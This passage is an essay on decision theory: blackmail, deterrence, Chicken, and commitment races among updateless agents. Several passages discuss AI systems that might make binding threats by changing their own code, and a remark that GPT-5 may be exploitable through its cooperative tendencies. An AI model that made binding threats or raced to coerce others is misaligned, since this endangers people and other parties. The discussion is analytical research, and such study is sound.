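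An agent might still hesitate to join an arrangement that reduces the harm from conflict, because this protection can encourage people to risk conflict, much as insurance can encourage carelessness. If a country knows that a lottery with the same odds of winning will replace any war, it may make demands that it would never have made with soldiers' lives at stake. Each conflict would do less harm, but conflicts could become more frequent, and the other side might have to concede more often.

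DiGiovanni considers two conditions that might rule this out. The first is that an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other party takes part. The second is that its demands are the same as if it had known beforehand that the other party would not take part. An agent can meet the first condition but fail the second. For example, it might demand 60% from everyone because it expects most of them to take part, although it would have demanded only 50% from a party it knew would not. Researchers don't yet agree whether the second condition is necessary.

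The result of DiGiovanni and colleagues also requires each player to be certain that the other won't punish her for being willing to renegotiate, and that adding the safe outcomes to her set won't lead the other to withdraw outcomes she would have preferred. They argue that the other player would have no reason to do either. The research plan is more cautious and concedes that agents might respond to a crude fact, such as whether someone renegotiates at all, and bargain harder against everyone who does. It also says that the published program needs repair because offering its fallback unconditionally invites exploitation.

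Their proof also assumes that the players choose their programs independently, so neither can influence the other by committing first. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the argument may not need this assumption, but he thinks it needs more checking.

All of this relies on commitments that others can inspect. DiGiovanni mentions the view that an agent who follows updateless decision theory doesn't need them, but he sets the question aside and counts a decision to follow that theory as a commitment. Either way, the other party has to learn more about such an agent than the driver had to learn about the hitchhiker, which was only whether the hitchhiker would pay. Before agreeing to replace a war with a lottery, a country has to know what its rival is demanding and what the rival would have demanded without the lottery. It will never observe that second demand, so it has to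 infer it from the rival's code or from whatever else it can learn about how the rival decides.

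## Blackmail and the predictable refusal to pay

A blackmailer threatens to leave her victim worse off than if they had never met, whereas a responder who rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game ends up no worse off than if she had never met the proposer. Carrying out the threat usually hurts the blackmailer too, so she makes it only if she expects the victim to pay. People who would predictably refuse might therefore never be threatened, even though nothing binds them to refuse.

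### A threat that runs by itself

Yudkowsky and Soares test this idea with a case called the mechanical blackmail, which Soares and Benja Fallenstein first described in 2015. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once she starts the program, it sends the victim a blackmail letter, and she can't stop it. She predicts people perfectly. Because she doesn't want to incriminate herself, she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

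A causal reasoner who receives the letter sees that the program is already running. He pays because he would lose $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing. An evidential reasoner also knows that the program is running, and he pays because learning that he had paid would be better news than learning that he had refused. The blackmailer foresees this, so she blackmails both of them and each loses $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that both would gladly pay beforehand for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

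An FDT agent asks what his decision procedure should output for the situation "I have received the letter". If the output is "pay", the blackmailer predicts it and starts the program, and he loses $1,000. If it is "refuse", she predicts that and leaves him alone, so he loses nothing. He therefore refuses. Because the blackmailer never makes a mistake, he never has to act on this decision.

### How accurate the blackmailer must be

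Suppose instead that the blackmailer is right with probability p about both kinds of victim. One who would refuse receives the letter only when she is wrong, so he loses (1 − p)(1,000,000) dollars on average. One who would pay receives it when she is right and loses p(1,000). Refusing is the better policy when

1,000,000(1 − p) < 1,000p,

which simplifies to p > 1,000,000/1,001,000, or about 0.999.

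| Blackmailer's accuracy | Average loss if he would refuse | Average loss if he would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $100,000 | $900 |
| 99% | $10,000 | $990 |
| 99.9% | $1,000 | $999 |
| 99.99% | $100 | $999.90 |

The hitchhiker faced the same two sums, but he did better by paying as long as the driver was slightly more accurate than a coin flip. In the desert, either policy can lose the traveller $1,000,000, since he loses it if he would pay and the driver is wrong about him, or if he would refuse and she is right. The better policy is therefore the one that leads to that loss less often. A blackmail victim who would pay never risks the large loss. Refusing would save him $1,000 but risk $1,000,000, so it is better only if the chance of that loss is below about one in a thousand. The agent who takes the left box in Bomb makes the same kind of trade, risking her life to save $100, which is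 worthwhile only because the predictor is almost never wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares assume a slightly different error, in which the blackmailer always recognises people who would pay but sometimes mistakes a refuser for one of them. If she does this 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent then refuses even after receiving the letter, when he knows that she has misjudged him and that he is about to lose $1,000,000. They add that he would pay if the error rate were 0.011%. At that rate refusing would cost only $110 on average, so they presumably mean 0.11%, at which it would cost $1,100.

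An FDT agent therefore doesn't refuse all blackmail. If the demand is c dollars and the blackmailer's accuracy is p, refusing is better only when p is greater than 1,000,000/(1,000,000 + c). The agent should pay up to about $10,100 if the blackmailer is 99% accurate, and up to about $111,000 if she is 90% accurate. A less accurate blackmailer can get more money from the agent.

When the demand is $1,000 and the blackmailer's predictions are 99% accurate, the target gains nothing from being predictable. He pays, just as a causal reasoner would, and loses $990 on average. A device that visibly bound him to refuse would save him the full $990. At the same accuracy, the hitchhiker's policy of paying was worth about 99% as much to him as a device that bound him to pay.

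These calculations assume that the blackmailer starts the program whenever she predicts payment. With 99% accuracy, that could be foolish, because she also loses $1,000,000 if the victim refuses. To expect a profit, she has to be more than 99.9% sure that the victim will pay, and a prediction of payment can make her that sure only if more than about 91% of people would pay. If one person in ten would refuse, she should threaten nobody. Refusers therefore protect payers as well, and an FDT agent who believes that many others reason as he does has a further reason to refuse. Most real blackmailers have much less to lose, though, so deterring them would take many more refusers.

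Refusing is much easier to justify when it doesn't bring about the damage. In an example from *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a homeowner has heard a rumour that his house has termites, which would cost him $1,000,000. An honest predictor sends him a letter, explaining that she wrote because exactly one of two things is true. Either the house has no termites and he will pay her $1,000, or it has termites and he won't pay. An evidential reasoner pays, since paying would be good news about his house. Causal reasoners and FDT agents refuse, because paying can't affect whether the house has termites. However accurate the predictor is, people who would pay have termites just as often as people who wouldn't, and they sometimes lose $1,000 as well.

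### When the blackmailer does not adapt

Refusing helps the victim of the mechanical blackmail only because the blackmailer avoids people who would refuse. Suppose everyone knows that she makes threats regardless of what she predicts. Refusing would then cost the victim $1,000,000, while paying would cost $1,000. An FDT agent would pay in this case, because being someone who refuses would not prevent the threat.

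He may also pay when such blackmailers are rare, if he can't tell them from the others. Even if the others all predict perfectly, refusing is the better policy only when fewer than one potential blackmailer in a thousand makes threats regardless of what he is predicted to do. Blackmailers therefore have a reason to ignore predictions, or at least to appear to.

Armstrong (2010), in *The Blackmail Equation*, analysed this problem with a story about a baron who threatens to reveal his affair with a countess. (Armstrong presented the model as his own understanding of one that Yudkowsky had explained at a workshop.) If the affair becomes public, each of them loses 100. If the countess pays, 10 passes from her to the baron. The baron can choose among four tactics, and he considers how the countess would respond if she knew which one he had chosen:

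| Baron's tactic | Countess's best reply | Baron gets | Countess gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep silent whatever she does | Not pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal whatever she does | Not pay | −100 | −100 |
| Reveal only if she pays | Not pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal only if she doesn't pay | Pay | 10 | −10 |

He chooses the last tactic, and she pays. He could also threaten to burn down his own palace if she refused. He would lose nothing by making this threat, because she would pay and he would never have to carry it out.

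This reasoning works only if the countess treats the baron's tactic as fixed while he considers how she would respond to each of his options. Armstrong calls the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage" and argues that two agents can't both hold it over each other. Newcomb's predictor holds it too, because the predictor can make the box's contents depend on the agent's choice, while the agent must take the predictor's rule as given.

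If instead the countess's policy is never to pay, and the baron takes that as fixed, he would lose 100 by revealing the affair and gain nothing. He keeps silent, and neither loses anything. If neither adapts, the affair comes out and both lose 100. The payoffs are the same in every case, so we can't predict from them who will adapt.

Readers of Armstrong's essay disagreed about whether the outcome depends on who commits first. One asked what would stop the countess from having already committed herself never to respond to blackmail. Another answered, "Who precommits first wins", because a later commitment by the countess won't stop a baron who has already bound himself from carrying out his threat. A third denied that anyone commits first, since an agent's source code already determines how she will respond to every threat. A fourth concluded that whenever an agent wishes she had committed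 herself earlier, she should act as though she had. The baron would then see in the countess's code that she wouldn't respond to blackmail, and he wouldn't threaten her.

That is the FDT agent's answer, and it works against a baron who reads her code before choosing a tactic. But the baron can follow the same advice. He might wish he had committed to blackmailing her regardless of her code, and so act as though he had. Like the proposer and the responder in the ultimatum game, each would have wanted to commit to the policy that wins if the other adapts.

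The most careful suggestion was that the countess should pay a blackmailer only if he would threaten even people who were sure to refuse, and nobody had deliberately made him that way. A policy of refusing him would not prevent the threat. But if someone has made himself threaten people regardless of whether they would refuse, in order to profit from blackmail, a policy of refusing him removes his reason to make that change. The countess would therefore have to treat two blackmailers with identical code differently because of how they came to have it, and the one who had altered himself would have good reason to hide this from her.

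One workshop participant wrote that the model showed only that a countess with a certain design can be blackmailed, not that everyone can. The participant thought the likely solution was to "respond to offers, not to threats". Another comment was that nobody had yet designed a procedure that reliably did so.

### Telling threats from offers

A common way to distinguish threats from offers is to ask what the speaker would do if the other party couldn't respond. If the hitchhiker could never pay, the driver would leave him in the desert, so she is making him an offer. If the blackmail victim couldn't pay, the blackmailer wouldn't start a program that would cost her $1,000,000, so she is making a threat. Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings also depends on whether the speaker would want to carry out what she announces.

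An FDT agent doesn't need this distinction to treat the driver and the blackmailer differently. In both cases he compares what the other party would do if she expected him to pay with what she would do if she expected him to refuse. He pays the driver because she would leave him to die if she expected him to refuse, and he refuses the blackmailer because she would then leave him alone.

This test doesn't always match ordinary usage. Suppose a newspaper has offered a photographer $20,000 for some compromising pictures, and he offers to sell them to their subject at the same price. If she couldn't respond, he would sell them to the newspaper, so by this test he is making her an offer, though many people would still call it blackmail. Refusing him would deter nothing if the newspaper's bid was unsolicited. But if he asked for the bid to make his demand more convincing, he did so because he expected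 her to pay. We would then have to apply the test to what he would have done if he had never expected to deal with her, which is much harder to find out.

Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat can also depend on custom. When someone tells his housemate that he'll take out the rubbish if she cleans the kitchen, he is making an offer if the rubbish was nobody's job, but something closer to a threat if it was his.

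A comment under the forum post *Duller blackmail definitions* treats blackmail as a problem of dividing a gain. If the blackmailer will publish without a deal, both sides gain from silence, and a natural division is for each to keep what silence saves them. A blackmailer who also asks for money is demanding more than this share. In the mechanical blackmail, silence saves each side $1,000,000, and the demand would change the division to $1,001,000 for the blackmailer and $999,000 for the victim.

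This suggests that the victim could use Yudkowsky's policy for unfair offers in the ultimatum game and refuse just often enough that the blackmailer gains nothing on average by asking. She gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $1,000,000 if he doesn't, so he has to refuse only slightly more than one demand in a thousand. If she knows this and cares about her average profit, she won't blackmail him.

It also reduces his loss when she threatens him by mistake from $1,000,000 to an average of about $2,000. So this policy is better than always paying if she is right more than about two thirds of the time about which victims would be profitable.

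However, the blackmailer must not be able to foresee the random draw, or she would threaten him only when he was going to pay. Publication must also cost her a lot. If it cost her only $1,000, he would have to refuse at least half the time to deter her, and she would have to be about 99.8% accurate for refusing that often to be better than always paying.

Another drawback of refusing to respond to threats is that some threats protect people. In Armstrong's story, the countess's brother, an archduke, tells the baron that he will shoot him if he blackmails her. This is a threat because the archduke doesn't want to shoot anyone and says it only to influence the baron. A baron who ignored threats would go ahead with the blackmail. We can hold that the baron should give in to the archduke, and that the countess should defy the baron, only if we have a view about what each of them is entitled to.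 The distinction between threats and offers therefore depends partly on the same judgements of fairness that the players in the ultimatum game couldn't agree on.

### Carrying out a threat that has failed

If the baron blackmailed the countess anyway, the archduke would gain nothing by shooting him. A threatener needs to follow through as much as a refuser does. In the mechanical blackmail, a program carries out the threat. The blackmailer can't stop it once it is running, so she has a binding commitment, while her victim has only his policy.

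Without the program, the blackmailer has to decide after the deadline whether to publish. Like Row in Schelling's game, she has no causal reason to carry out her threat, and a victim who knows she reasons causally can safely keep his money whichever decision theory he follows. One commenter complained that Armstrong had avoided the hardest part of the problem by assuming that the baron could credibly commit to something he would rather not do.

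*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a 1959 lecture by the RAND Corporation analyst Daniel Ellsberg, centres on the difficulty of making a threat plausible. It uses a game in which a victim can resist or comply and a threatener can accept or punish. Carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener or is irrational, so she has to make hers plausible enough for the victim to comply. How plausible it must be depends on the stakes. If she demands $1,000 and publishing the victim's secret would do him $1,000,000 of damage, a causal reasoner pays when he thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that she will publish if he refuses, so a slight suspicion that she is spiteful would be enough to make him pay.

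Ellsberg applied the same analysis to deterrence. A state that threatens to answer a nuclear attack in kind may have no reason to do so when the time comes. Once its own cities are destroyed, retaliating would kill millions of people without saving any of its citizens.

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) examined the morality of deterrent intentions. In what he called special deterrent situations, a defender can prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack only by intending to inflict terrible harm on innocent people if it occurs. Kavka argued that it could be right to form this intention because so much depends on it, even though carrying it out would be wrong. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, he observed that such intentions may prevent serious offences without harming anyone.

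But he also argued that a rational and morally good person can't form this intention, for much the same reason that she can't intend to drink the toxin in his puzzle. To form it, she would first have to corrupt herself deliberately. A state led by such people would therefore need something like a commitment device, even if the device only changed its leaders' characters.

Gauthier replied in 1984 that retaliating can itself be rational. As MacIntosh (1991) explains in *Retaliation Rationalized*, Gauthier applied his early view of dispositions to the intention to retaliate and concluded that if the intention is worth having, it is rational to act on it.

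Suppose a state would lose 100 from an unanswered attack and 150 from an attack followed by retaliation. If the intention to retaliate reduces the chance of an attack from 10% to 2%, the expected loss falls from 10 to 3. With these losses, the intention is worth having if it reduces the chance of an attack by more than a third. If the state also cares about the people its missiles would kill, its loss from an attack followed by retaliation might be 1,000. The same intention would then raise the expected loss from 10 to 20, and it would be worth having only if it made an attack less than a tenth as likely.

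An FDT agent who made this comparison would agree with Gauthier, provided the enemy's decision depended on a prediction of what she would do. She would retaliate after a failed threat for the same reason she would take the left box in Bomb. Anyone who thinks she should avoid the bomb will probably object more strongly to retaliation, because it would kill mostly other people.

The philosopher David Lewis sided with Kavka. In *Devil's Bargains*, he held that it could be right to form the intention to retaliate but wrong to carry it out. He also argued that if enough is at stake, acting irrationally is morally wrong too, so the moral paradox and the paradox about rationality become one. But he agreed with Gauthier that not every case of deterrence is paradoxical. For example, a state that retaliates to destroy missiles the enemy has yet to launch has an ordinary reason to retaliate, so even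 a causal reasoner would follow through.

Leaders might also want revenge. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* describes the view that a rational agent couldn't aim for senseless and destructive revenge. If this view is mistaken, vengeful leaders don't need Gauthier's argument, because they have a reason to retaliate when the time comes. Like the responders who reject low offers out of resentment, they would be predictable without following any special theory of rational choice.

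The game theorists Brams and Kilgour objected that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if precommitments ensure that the state will carry out its threats. This seems too strong, because the calculation requires only that an attack become less likely, and a potential attacker may hold back without being certain of retaliation. If it would lose a hundred times as much from retaliation as it could gain from an unanswered attack, a chance of retaliation slightly above 1% is enough to deter it. The state may therefore be able to deter attacks even if nobody, including its own leaders, knows whether it would retaliate.

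Gauthier's 1994 test, by which Row should drop her failed threat, also counts against retaliating. MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, explains that the test rules out even intending to retaliate, since on Gauthier's view one can rationally intend only what one expects will be rational to do. A state that followed the 1994 theory couldn't rationally adopt a deterrent threat, and an enemy who understood this would have less reason to fear retaliation. The state could avoid this problem by building a system that retaliated automatically, but that would be a binding commitment.

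Gauthier's 1994 test has the same effect on refusals. Once the letter has arrived, a victim who refuses loses $1,000,000. Without his policy of refusing, he would have paid and lost only $1,000. Under the test he should therefore pay, and a blackmailer who knew that the victim accepted the test would start the program.

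## Chicken, where each side wants its policy to be predicted first

In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each must decide whether to swerve. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one does, she gets −1 and the other driver gets 1. If neither does, they crash and each gets −10.

Each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other, so there are two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. Each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. The traditional way to win is to pull off the steering wheel and throw it out of the window where the other driver can see, so that he can only swerve or crash.

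A predictable policy can do the same job if only one driver makes predictions. Suppose that Bob predicts Alice's choice with accuracy p and does the opposite of what he expects. If Alice's policy is to go straight, she gets 1 when he is right and −10 when he is wrong, or 11p − 10 on average. If her policy is to swerve, she gets −1 when he is right and 0 when he is wrong, or −p on average. Going straight is the better policy when

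11p − 10 > −p,

which simplifies to p > 5/6, or about 83%. If Bob is 99% accurate, Alice averages 0.89 by going straight, and throwing out the wheel would gain her only another 0.11.

She has to keep to this policy even if she sees Bob going straight. A causal reasoner would swerve at that point, because losing 1 is better than losing 10, and if Bob foresaw this, he would go straight. An FDT agent keeps going because her policy rarely leads to this situation, which is also why she takes the left box in Bomb.

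This works for Alice because Bob adapts to her. But Bob may also have a policy that he wants Alice to predict.

### When both drivers predict

Suppose that every driver in a large population predicts perfectly, but some ignore what they learn and always go straight. The others respond to their predictions. They swerve for a driver who will go straight regardless, and they also swerve when they meet each other. (They would do equally well on average by tossing a coin to decide who gives way.)

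Let x be the share of drivers who ignore their predictions. Such a driver gets 1 from a responsive driver and −10 from another of her own kind, so she averages (1 − x) − 10x = 1 − 11x. A responsive driver loses 1 to each driver who ignores predictions and otherwise gets 0, so she averages −x. Ignoring predictions pays when

1 − 11x > −x,

that is, while fewer than one driver in ten does it.

If the more successful type spreads, the population settles at that share. Everyone then averages −0.1, and in 1% of meetings two drivers who ignore predictions crash, even though neither was wrong about the other.

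Drivers who couldn't predict at all would do just as well. In the symmetric equilibrium of ordinary Chicken, each driver randomly goes straight a tenth of the time, so 1% of meetings still end in a crash and the average payoff is still −0.1. Accurate predictions therefore don't prevent crashes when people can gain by ignoring them. Making crashes worse for the drivers does more to reduce them. If each driver lost 100 in a crash, only one driver in a hundred would ignore predictions at equilibrium, and one meeting in 10,000 would end in a crash.

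Two FDT drivers who know that they reason alike will either both swerve, for a payoff of 0 each, or both go straight, for −10 each, so they swerve. But a driver who wrongly believes that a stranger reasons as she does will also swerve, and if the stranger foresees this, he will go straight.

Language models may be open to this mistake. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) studies acausal interactions, in which agents influence each other without communicating or having any causal effect on each other. A reader commenting on a forum post whose main example was GPT-5 thought the post had shown that models are inclined to cooperate because they expect others to reason as they do, but that cooperation between different models also takes further, possibly quite advanced, abilities. The reader thought others could exploit a model with only the inclination, and saw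 some evidence that GPT-5 was vulnerable in this way.

### Committing before one knows

A population reaches the balance of one in ten only if drivers can find out how common each type is. A driver who fixes her policy before her only meeting has just her own beliefs to rely on. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 5% chance that Bob will go straight whatever he learns. She expects 1 − 11 × 0.05 = 0.45 from always going straight and −0.05 from responding to him, so she chooses always to go straight. If Bob believes the same about her, he makes the same choice and they crash. If each had put the chance at 15%, both would have chosen to respond and got 0.

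Either driver could avoid the crash by waiting to learn the other's policy and adapting to it, but would then lose to a driver who didn't wait. Daniel Kokotajlo described this problem in 2019 in *The Commitment Races problem*. He writes about "consequentialists", a word he uses narrowly for agents who look only at the expected consequences of an act and don't care how their present options came about. He calls such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to any credible threat unless their reputation matters enough to stop them. They would do better as a group if they all learned more about the world and each other before committing to anything, but each has an incentive to commit before the others do.

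Kokotajlo stresses that "first" refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, not to clock time. Suppose that on Monday Alice adopts a policy of going straight, and on Tuesday Bob does the same without having heard about hers. Neither was first in this sense, and they will crash when they meet on Wednesday. Or suppose Alice doesn't settle on going straight until Friday, but Bob predicted on Monday that she would and decided to swerve. Her policy then came first, although she adopted it four days after his decision.

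Parfit's island story contains a race of this kind. Parfit remarks that the companion with the bomb was foolish not to threaten to disregard any change in the man's disposition. If the companion had made that threat in time, the man would have gained nothing by becoming someone who ignores threats.

In a discussion of his essay, Kokotajlo argued that the better-informed party need not win. In his example, he knows nothing and commits himself to a plan that favours him. A cowardly opponent who knows enough to foresee this will go along with the plan, and will do worse than if they had known less.

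Another participant pointed out that a driver can wear a blindfold to counter an opponent who throws out the steering wheel, since a commitment is useless if the other side can't see it. If both drivers wear blindfolds and both know it, neither has any reason to throw out the wheel. Kokotajlo answered that putting on a blindfold is much like a commitment, because the driver commits to acting on the beliefs she already has, hoping the other driver will notice and adapt.

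People rarely end up in such races, partly because they can't bind themselves at will. Kokotajlo recalls a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets. He is concerned about AI systems, which might be able to make any threat binding by changing their own code and might have less reason to worry about their reputations. He says he isn't certain the problem is big.

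### How the race moves inside an agent's reasoning

An updateless agent can always do what she would have committed herself to do, so she seems to have no need to race to commit first. But she judges what she would have committed to by her beliefs at some earlier point, and she has to choose that point. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a bunch of commitments all at once. The agent settles how she will respond to every threat, offer and rival policy she might meet, including those she hasn't yet thought of.

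If she takes this step early, she relies on crude beliefs, but if she waits, she may already have worked out what others will do and will then choose a policy that accommodates them. She can lose the race without observing anything new, because she learns a rival's policy by working out what he would do. If the rival foresees that she will do this and adapt, he can choose his policy accordingly. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea and was later glad that he hadn't been able to bind himself to it.

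Martín Soto argued in 2024 that this difficulty reflects a trade-off that no version of updatelessness removes. He introduced the trade-off with a bet called counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $1,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth $450 on average, but an agent who has seen heads and cares only about the world she is in will refuse.

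The bet works equally well with a mathematical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even. An agent who calculates the digit and acts on the result loses the $450. But she may need the digit for something else, and she can't know in advance which facts she will need.

In Chicken, a driver must either let her choice depend on the other driver's policy or ignore it. If Alice goes straight only when she learns that Bob will swerve, she never crashes, but Bob can make her swerve by going straight. If she ignores his policy, she keeps her bargaining power but risks a crash.

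Soto argues that she can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and deciding afterwards what to use. If that decision depends on what she has learned about Bob, he can take advantage of that, and if it doesn't, she has gained nothing by learning it.

She must therefore use her initial beliefs, or prior, to decide which discoveries she will let affect her actions. Agents with different priors will decide differently, and their policies may clash even if each policy is the best available given its owner's prior. For example, the two drivers who each saw a 5% risk crashed even though neither made an error in reasoning.

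Soto also doubted that greater intelligence would solve the problem. Making a Go program more capable helps it beat humans but not copies of itself. More intelligent agents would be better at coordinating, but also at getting a little more than their share. He thought it unlikely that most superintelligent systems would settle on the same degree of updatelessness, or easily reach efficient agreements without falling into commitment races.

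A reader suggested a compromise: an agent who acts on everything she works out by reasoning but is updateless about what she observes. She would still leave the $1,000 in front of a full box, and she would never have a motive to avoid thinking. The reader accepted that she would lose money in bets about digits of pi. Bargaining is a more serious problem, because a rival could rely on her to work out his policy and yield to it. Soto replied that the compromise would be safe if everyone adopted it, but that nothing ensures they would.

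### Whether sound agents would race

Yudkowsky rejected the idea that an updateless agent is afraid of information. In his view, she responds to each discovery as her past self would have wanted, so learning something true shouldn't hurt her unless someone makes themselves worse off to punish her for learning it.

Soto agreed that an updateless agent needn't avoid learning anything. It only has to decide beforehand whether a discovery will change what it does. This removes the supposed reason to fear information, but it doesn't resolve the clash of priors. Alice can know that Bob is going straight and still go straight herself, in which case they crash.

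Another reader objected, as one of Armstrong's readers had, that updateless agents can't race, because an agent who calculates her decision is only discovering what it was always going to be. Soto answered that neither agent knows in advance what she will decide. While she is calculating, she may believe that her own stubbornness makes the other more likely to yield, and this belief affects her decision.

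Yudkowsky's main reply is that races to commit first occur only among agents who respond foolishly to apparent commitments. A sound agent doesn't reward others for committing first. If a rival demands an unfair share, she refuses, as with unfair offers in the ultimatum game, just often enough that he gains nothing by making the demand, however early he makes it.

The same policy works in Chicken. Suppose Alice regards 0 each as fair and meets Bob, who has fixed on going straight. If she goes straight with probability g, he averages (1 − g) − 10g = 1 − 11g. With g slightly above 1/11, or about 9%, he averages slightly less than the 0 he would have got by cooperating. If every other driver treats him this way, he does worse by fixing on going straight than by cooperating, no matter how few drivers do the same.

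Alice loses about 1.82 on average when she meets such a driver, instead of the 1 she would lose by always swerving, so she would do better to swerve and let others deter him. With g just above 1/11, Bob's policy becomes profitable again if even a few drivers always yield. With g at 20%, it becomes profitable only when more than about 55% of the others yield, but Alice loses an average of 2.8 each time she meets him.

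A second objection is that Bob can copy Alice's policy. He might find out which outcome she considers fair and punish her more the further it is from his own idea of fairness. She would then have a reason to adopt his idea, just as her policy gives him a reason to adopt hers. Yudkowsky denied that very capable agents would compete in this way, each trying to reason one level above the other. He expects them to play so that no agent gains by being more sophisticated than its opponent. That would be a good way to play, but Soto asked why most such agents should adopt it, since it is also an idea of fairness that others may not share.

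Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against a rival who chose his policy because he expected others to yield. It gives Alice much less reason to resist a rival who would have gone straight anyway, like the blackmailer who makes threats regardless of what she predicts. Kokotajlo accepts that an agent who never gives in to threats can't be exploited, because exploitation has to benefit someone. But such an agent may still be harmed, and might be better off giving in if enough of the agents she meets have already fixed their policies.

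Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem intermittently since 2009, said that he had made little progress and that others seemed stuck in the same place. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn this into a decision theory, even informally. Dai found it just as plausible that capable agents would try to win the races by being as clever as they could, or would both race and trade. Yudkowsky conceded that he didn't know how to resolve a basic structural problem. He said he had been describing properties that a solution should have, without claiming to have one.

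This matters for the claim that predictable policies can replace commitments. Under FDT and UDT, an agent should choose the best policy given how others respond to it. In Chicken, their response depends on what they expect from her and on whether they still respond to her policy at all, and neither theory specifies what she should believe about either before she has looked.

Kokotajlo thinks there may be no simple rule of this family that does well among many different agents who can learn about each other and change themselves. He has more hope for the kind of judgement people use, including a sense of when someone is exploiting them and norms of fairness that have survived in practice. Dai replied that people are rather bad at this, since governments negotiate with terrorists fairly often. Kokotajlo answered that kidnapping is still rare, even though most people would probably pay to free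 someone they love. He credits governments with suppressing it, so this success depends more on enforcement than on people's dispositions.

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but that the usual arguments for this don't justify the confidence people place in them.

### Policies with exceptions

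An agent could try to remedy this by attaching conditions to her policy. A driver could resolve to go straight unless she learns that the other driver fixed his policy first, in which case she swerves. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay argued that such conditions remove the danger of committing in ignorance, because the agent can provide for discoveries she hasn't made yet. This reader considered commitment just another name for predictable behaviour, so on this view nothing has to bind the agent.

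Kokotajlo replied that the race is then about which conditions to include. Thinking of the right exceptions takes time, and meanwhile the agent may realise that a certain kind of rival will threaten her whatever she decides. If she is a coward, she will add an exception for him, which means yielding to him before they have met.

Another suggestion was to commit only to a procedure. When two parties meet, they would agree on a picture of the facts, using whatever they know by then, and then apply a rule such as the Nash bargaining solution. An agent who did this could keep learning. But she would still have to decide early which procedures and rules to accept, and the other party might have decided differently.

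The essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that an agent can think for as long as she likes about what to commit to, provided that she commits before she simulates the other party. Neither side then gains by making an extreme threat, because the other will have fixed its policy before learning of the threat.

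Two parties who commit without looking may still demand incompatible shares, so the essay proposes a graded punishment. In its example, each party demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51%. Each punishment triggers a further, smaller one, until both parties are left with 47%. Without the second part of the rule, a party could demand 70% in case the other asked for only 30%, and would still get 49% if the other asked for more.

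So the parties lose little if their demands overlap slightly. But the loss grows quickly, because under the same rule each party loses three percentage points for every extra point that both demand. If both demanded 60%, each would be left with 20%, and if both demanded two thirds or more, they would destroy the whole pie. The rule therefore works only if the parties' expectations are already close.

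Soon after publishing the essay, its author became less certain and put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other party accurately before committing. A few days later, the author noticed a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add another exception to her policy and yield to anyone who became unyielding before he knew that she would yield. This saves her from a damaging clash with him, and it seems to encourage nobody to become unyielding, because it excludes anyone who did so to exploit it. But if agents add this exception, a party who commits in complete ignorance wins, so agents again have a reason to race to commit first.

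Under the exception, Alice would swerve in Chicken for a Bob who threw away his wheel without thinking about how she would react. She would have to distinguish him from a Bob who had thought about it and hid that, as the countess in Armstrong's story had to distinguish two blackmailers with the same code. A reader of *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that she should refuse both, because if most unyielding parties started out as greedy ones who hid their origins, people will come to suspect them all, and becoming unyielding will no longer bring any advantage. The author found this plausible but became less confident that races end fairly, and now claims only that graded punishment keeps a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

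### Revising a policy without giving it away

An early policy may also be bad because the agent overlooked a possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what an updateless agent should do when she thinks of something that would have changed her policy. A closed-minded agent keeps to her original policy, while an open-minded one works out what probability she should have given the new possibility at the start and follows the policy that would have been best on those revised beliefs.

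Their example is a game of Chicken in which a perfect predictor moves first. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor goes straight, and −10 if they crash. At first she knows only of normal predictors, which swerve if they foresee that she will go straight. Her best policy is to go straight whichever move she sees the predictor make, and she expects it to swerve.

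Instead, she sees him going straight. It now occurs to her that he might be "crazy", meaning that he goes straight whatever she does. Let c be the probability she now thinks she should have given this at the start. A policy of going straight would then have been worth −10c on average, and a policy of swerving −1, since both kinds of predictor would go straight against a policy of swerving. So she swerves if c is above one in ten. If c is one half, for instance, going straight would have been worth −5 on average, which is worse than the −1 from swerving.

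Alice asks only what her policy should have been from the beginning. If c is 5%, she keeps going straight, even though the predictor is now heading towards her. An agent who updated in the ordinary way would instead treat the predictor's choice as evidence that he is crazy, or would take his choice as given and swerve.

But a normal predictor can foresee this. If c is above one in ten, he goes straight on purpose, which makes Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve. If she were closed-minded, he would have swerved instead. Macé and colleagues call this exploitation and consider a second version of open-mindedness, in which she revises her policy only when doing so doesn't leave her open to exploitation. In this game, she would then never revise it and would crash into every crazy predictor.

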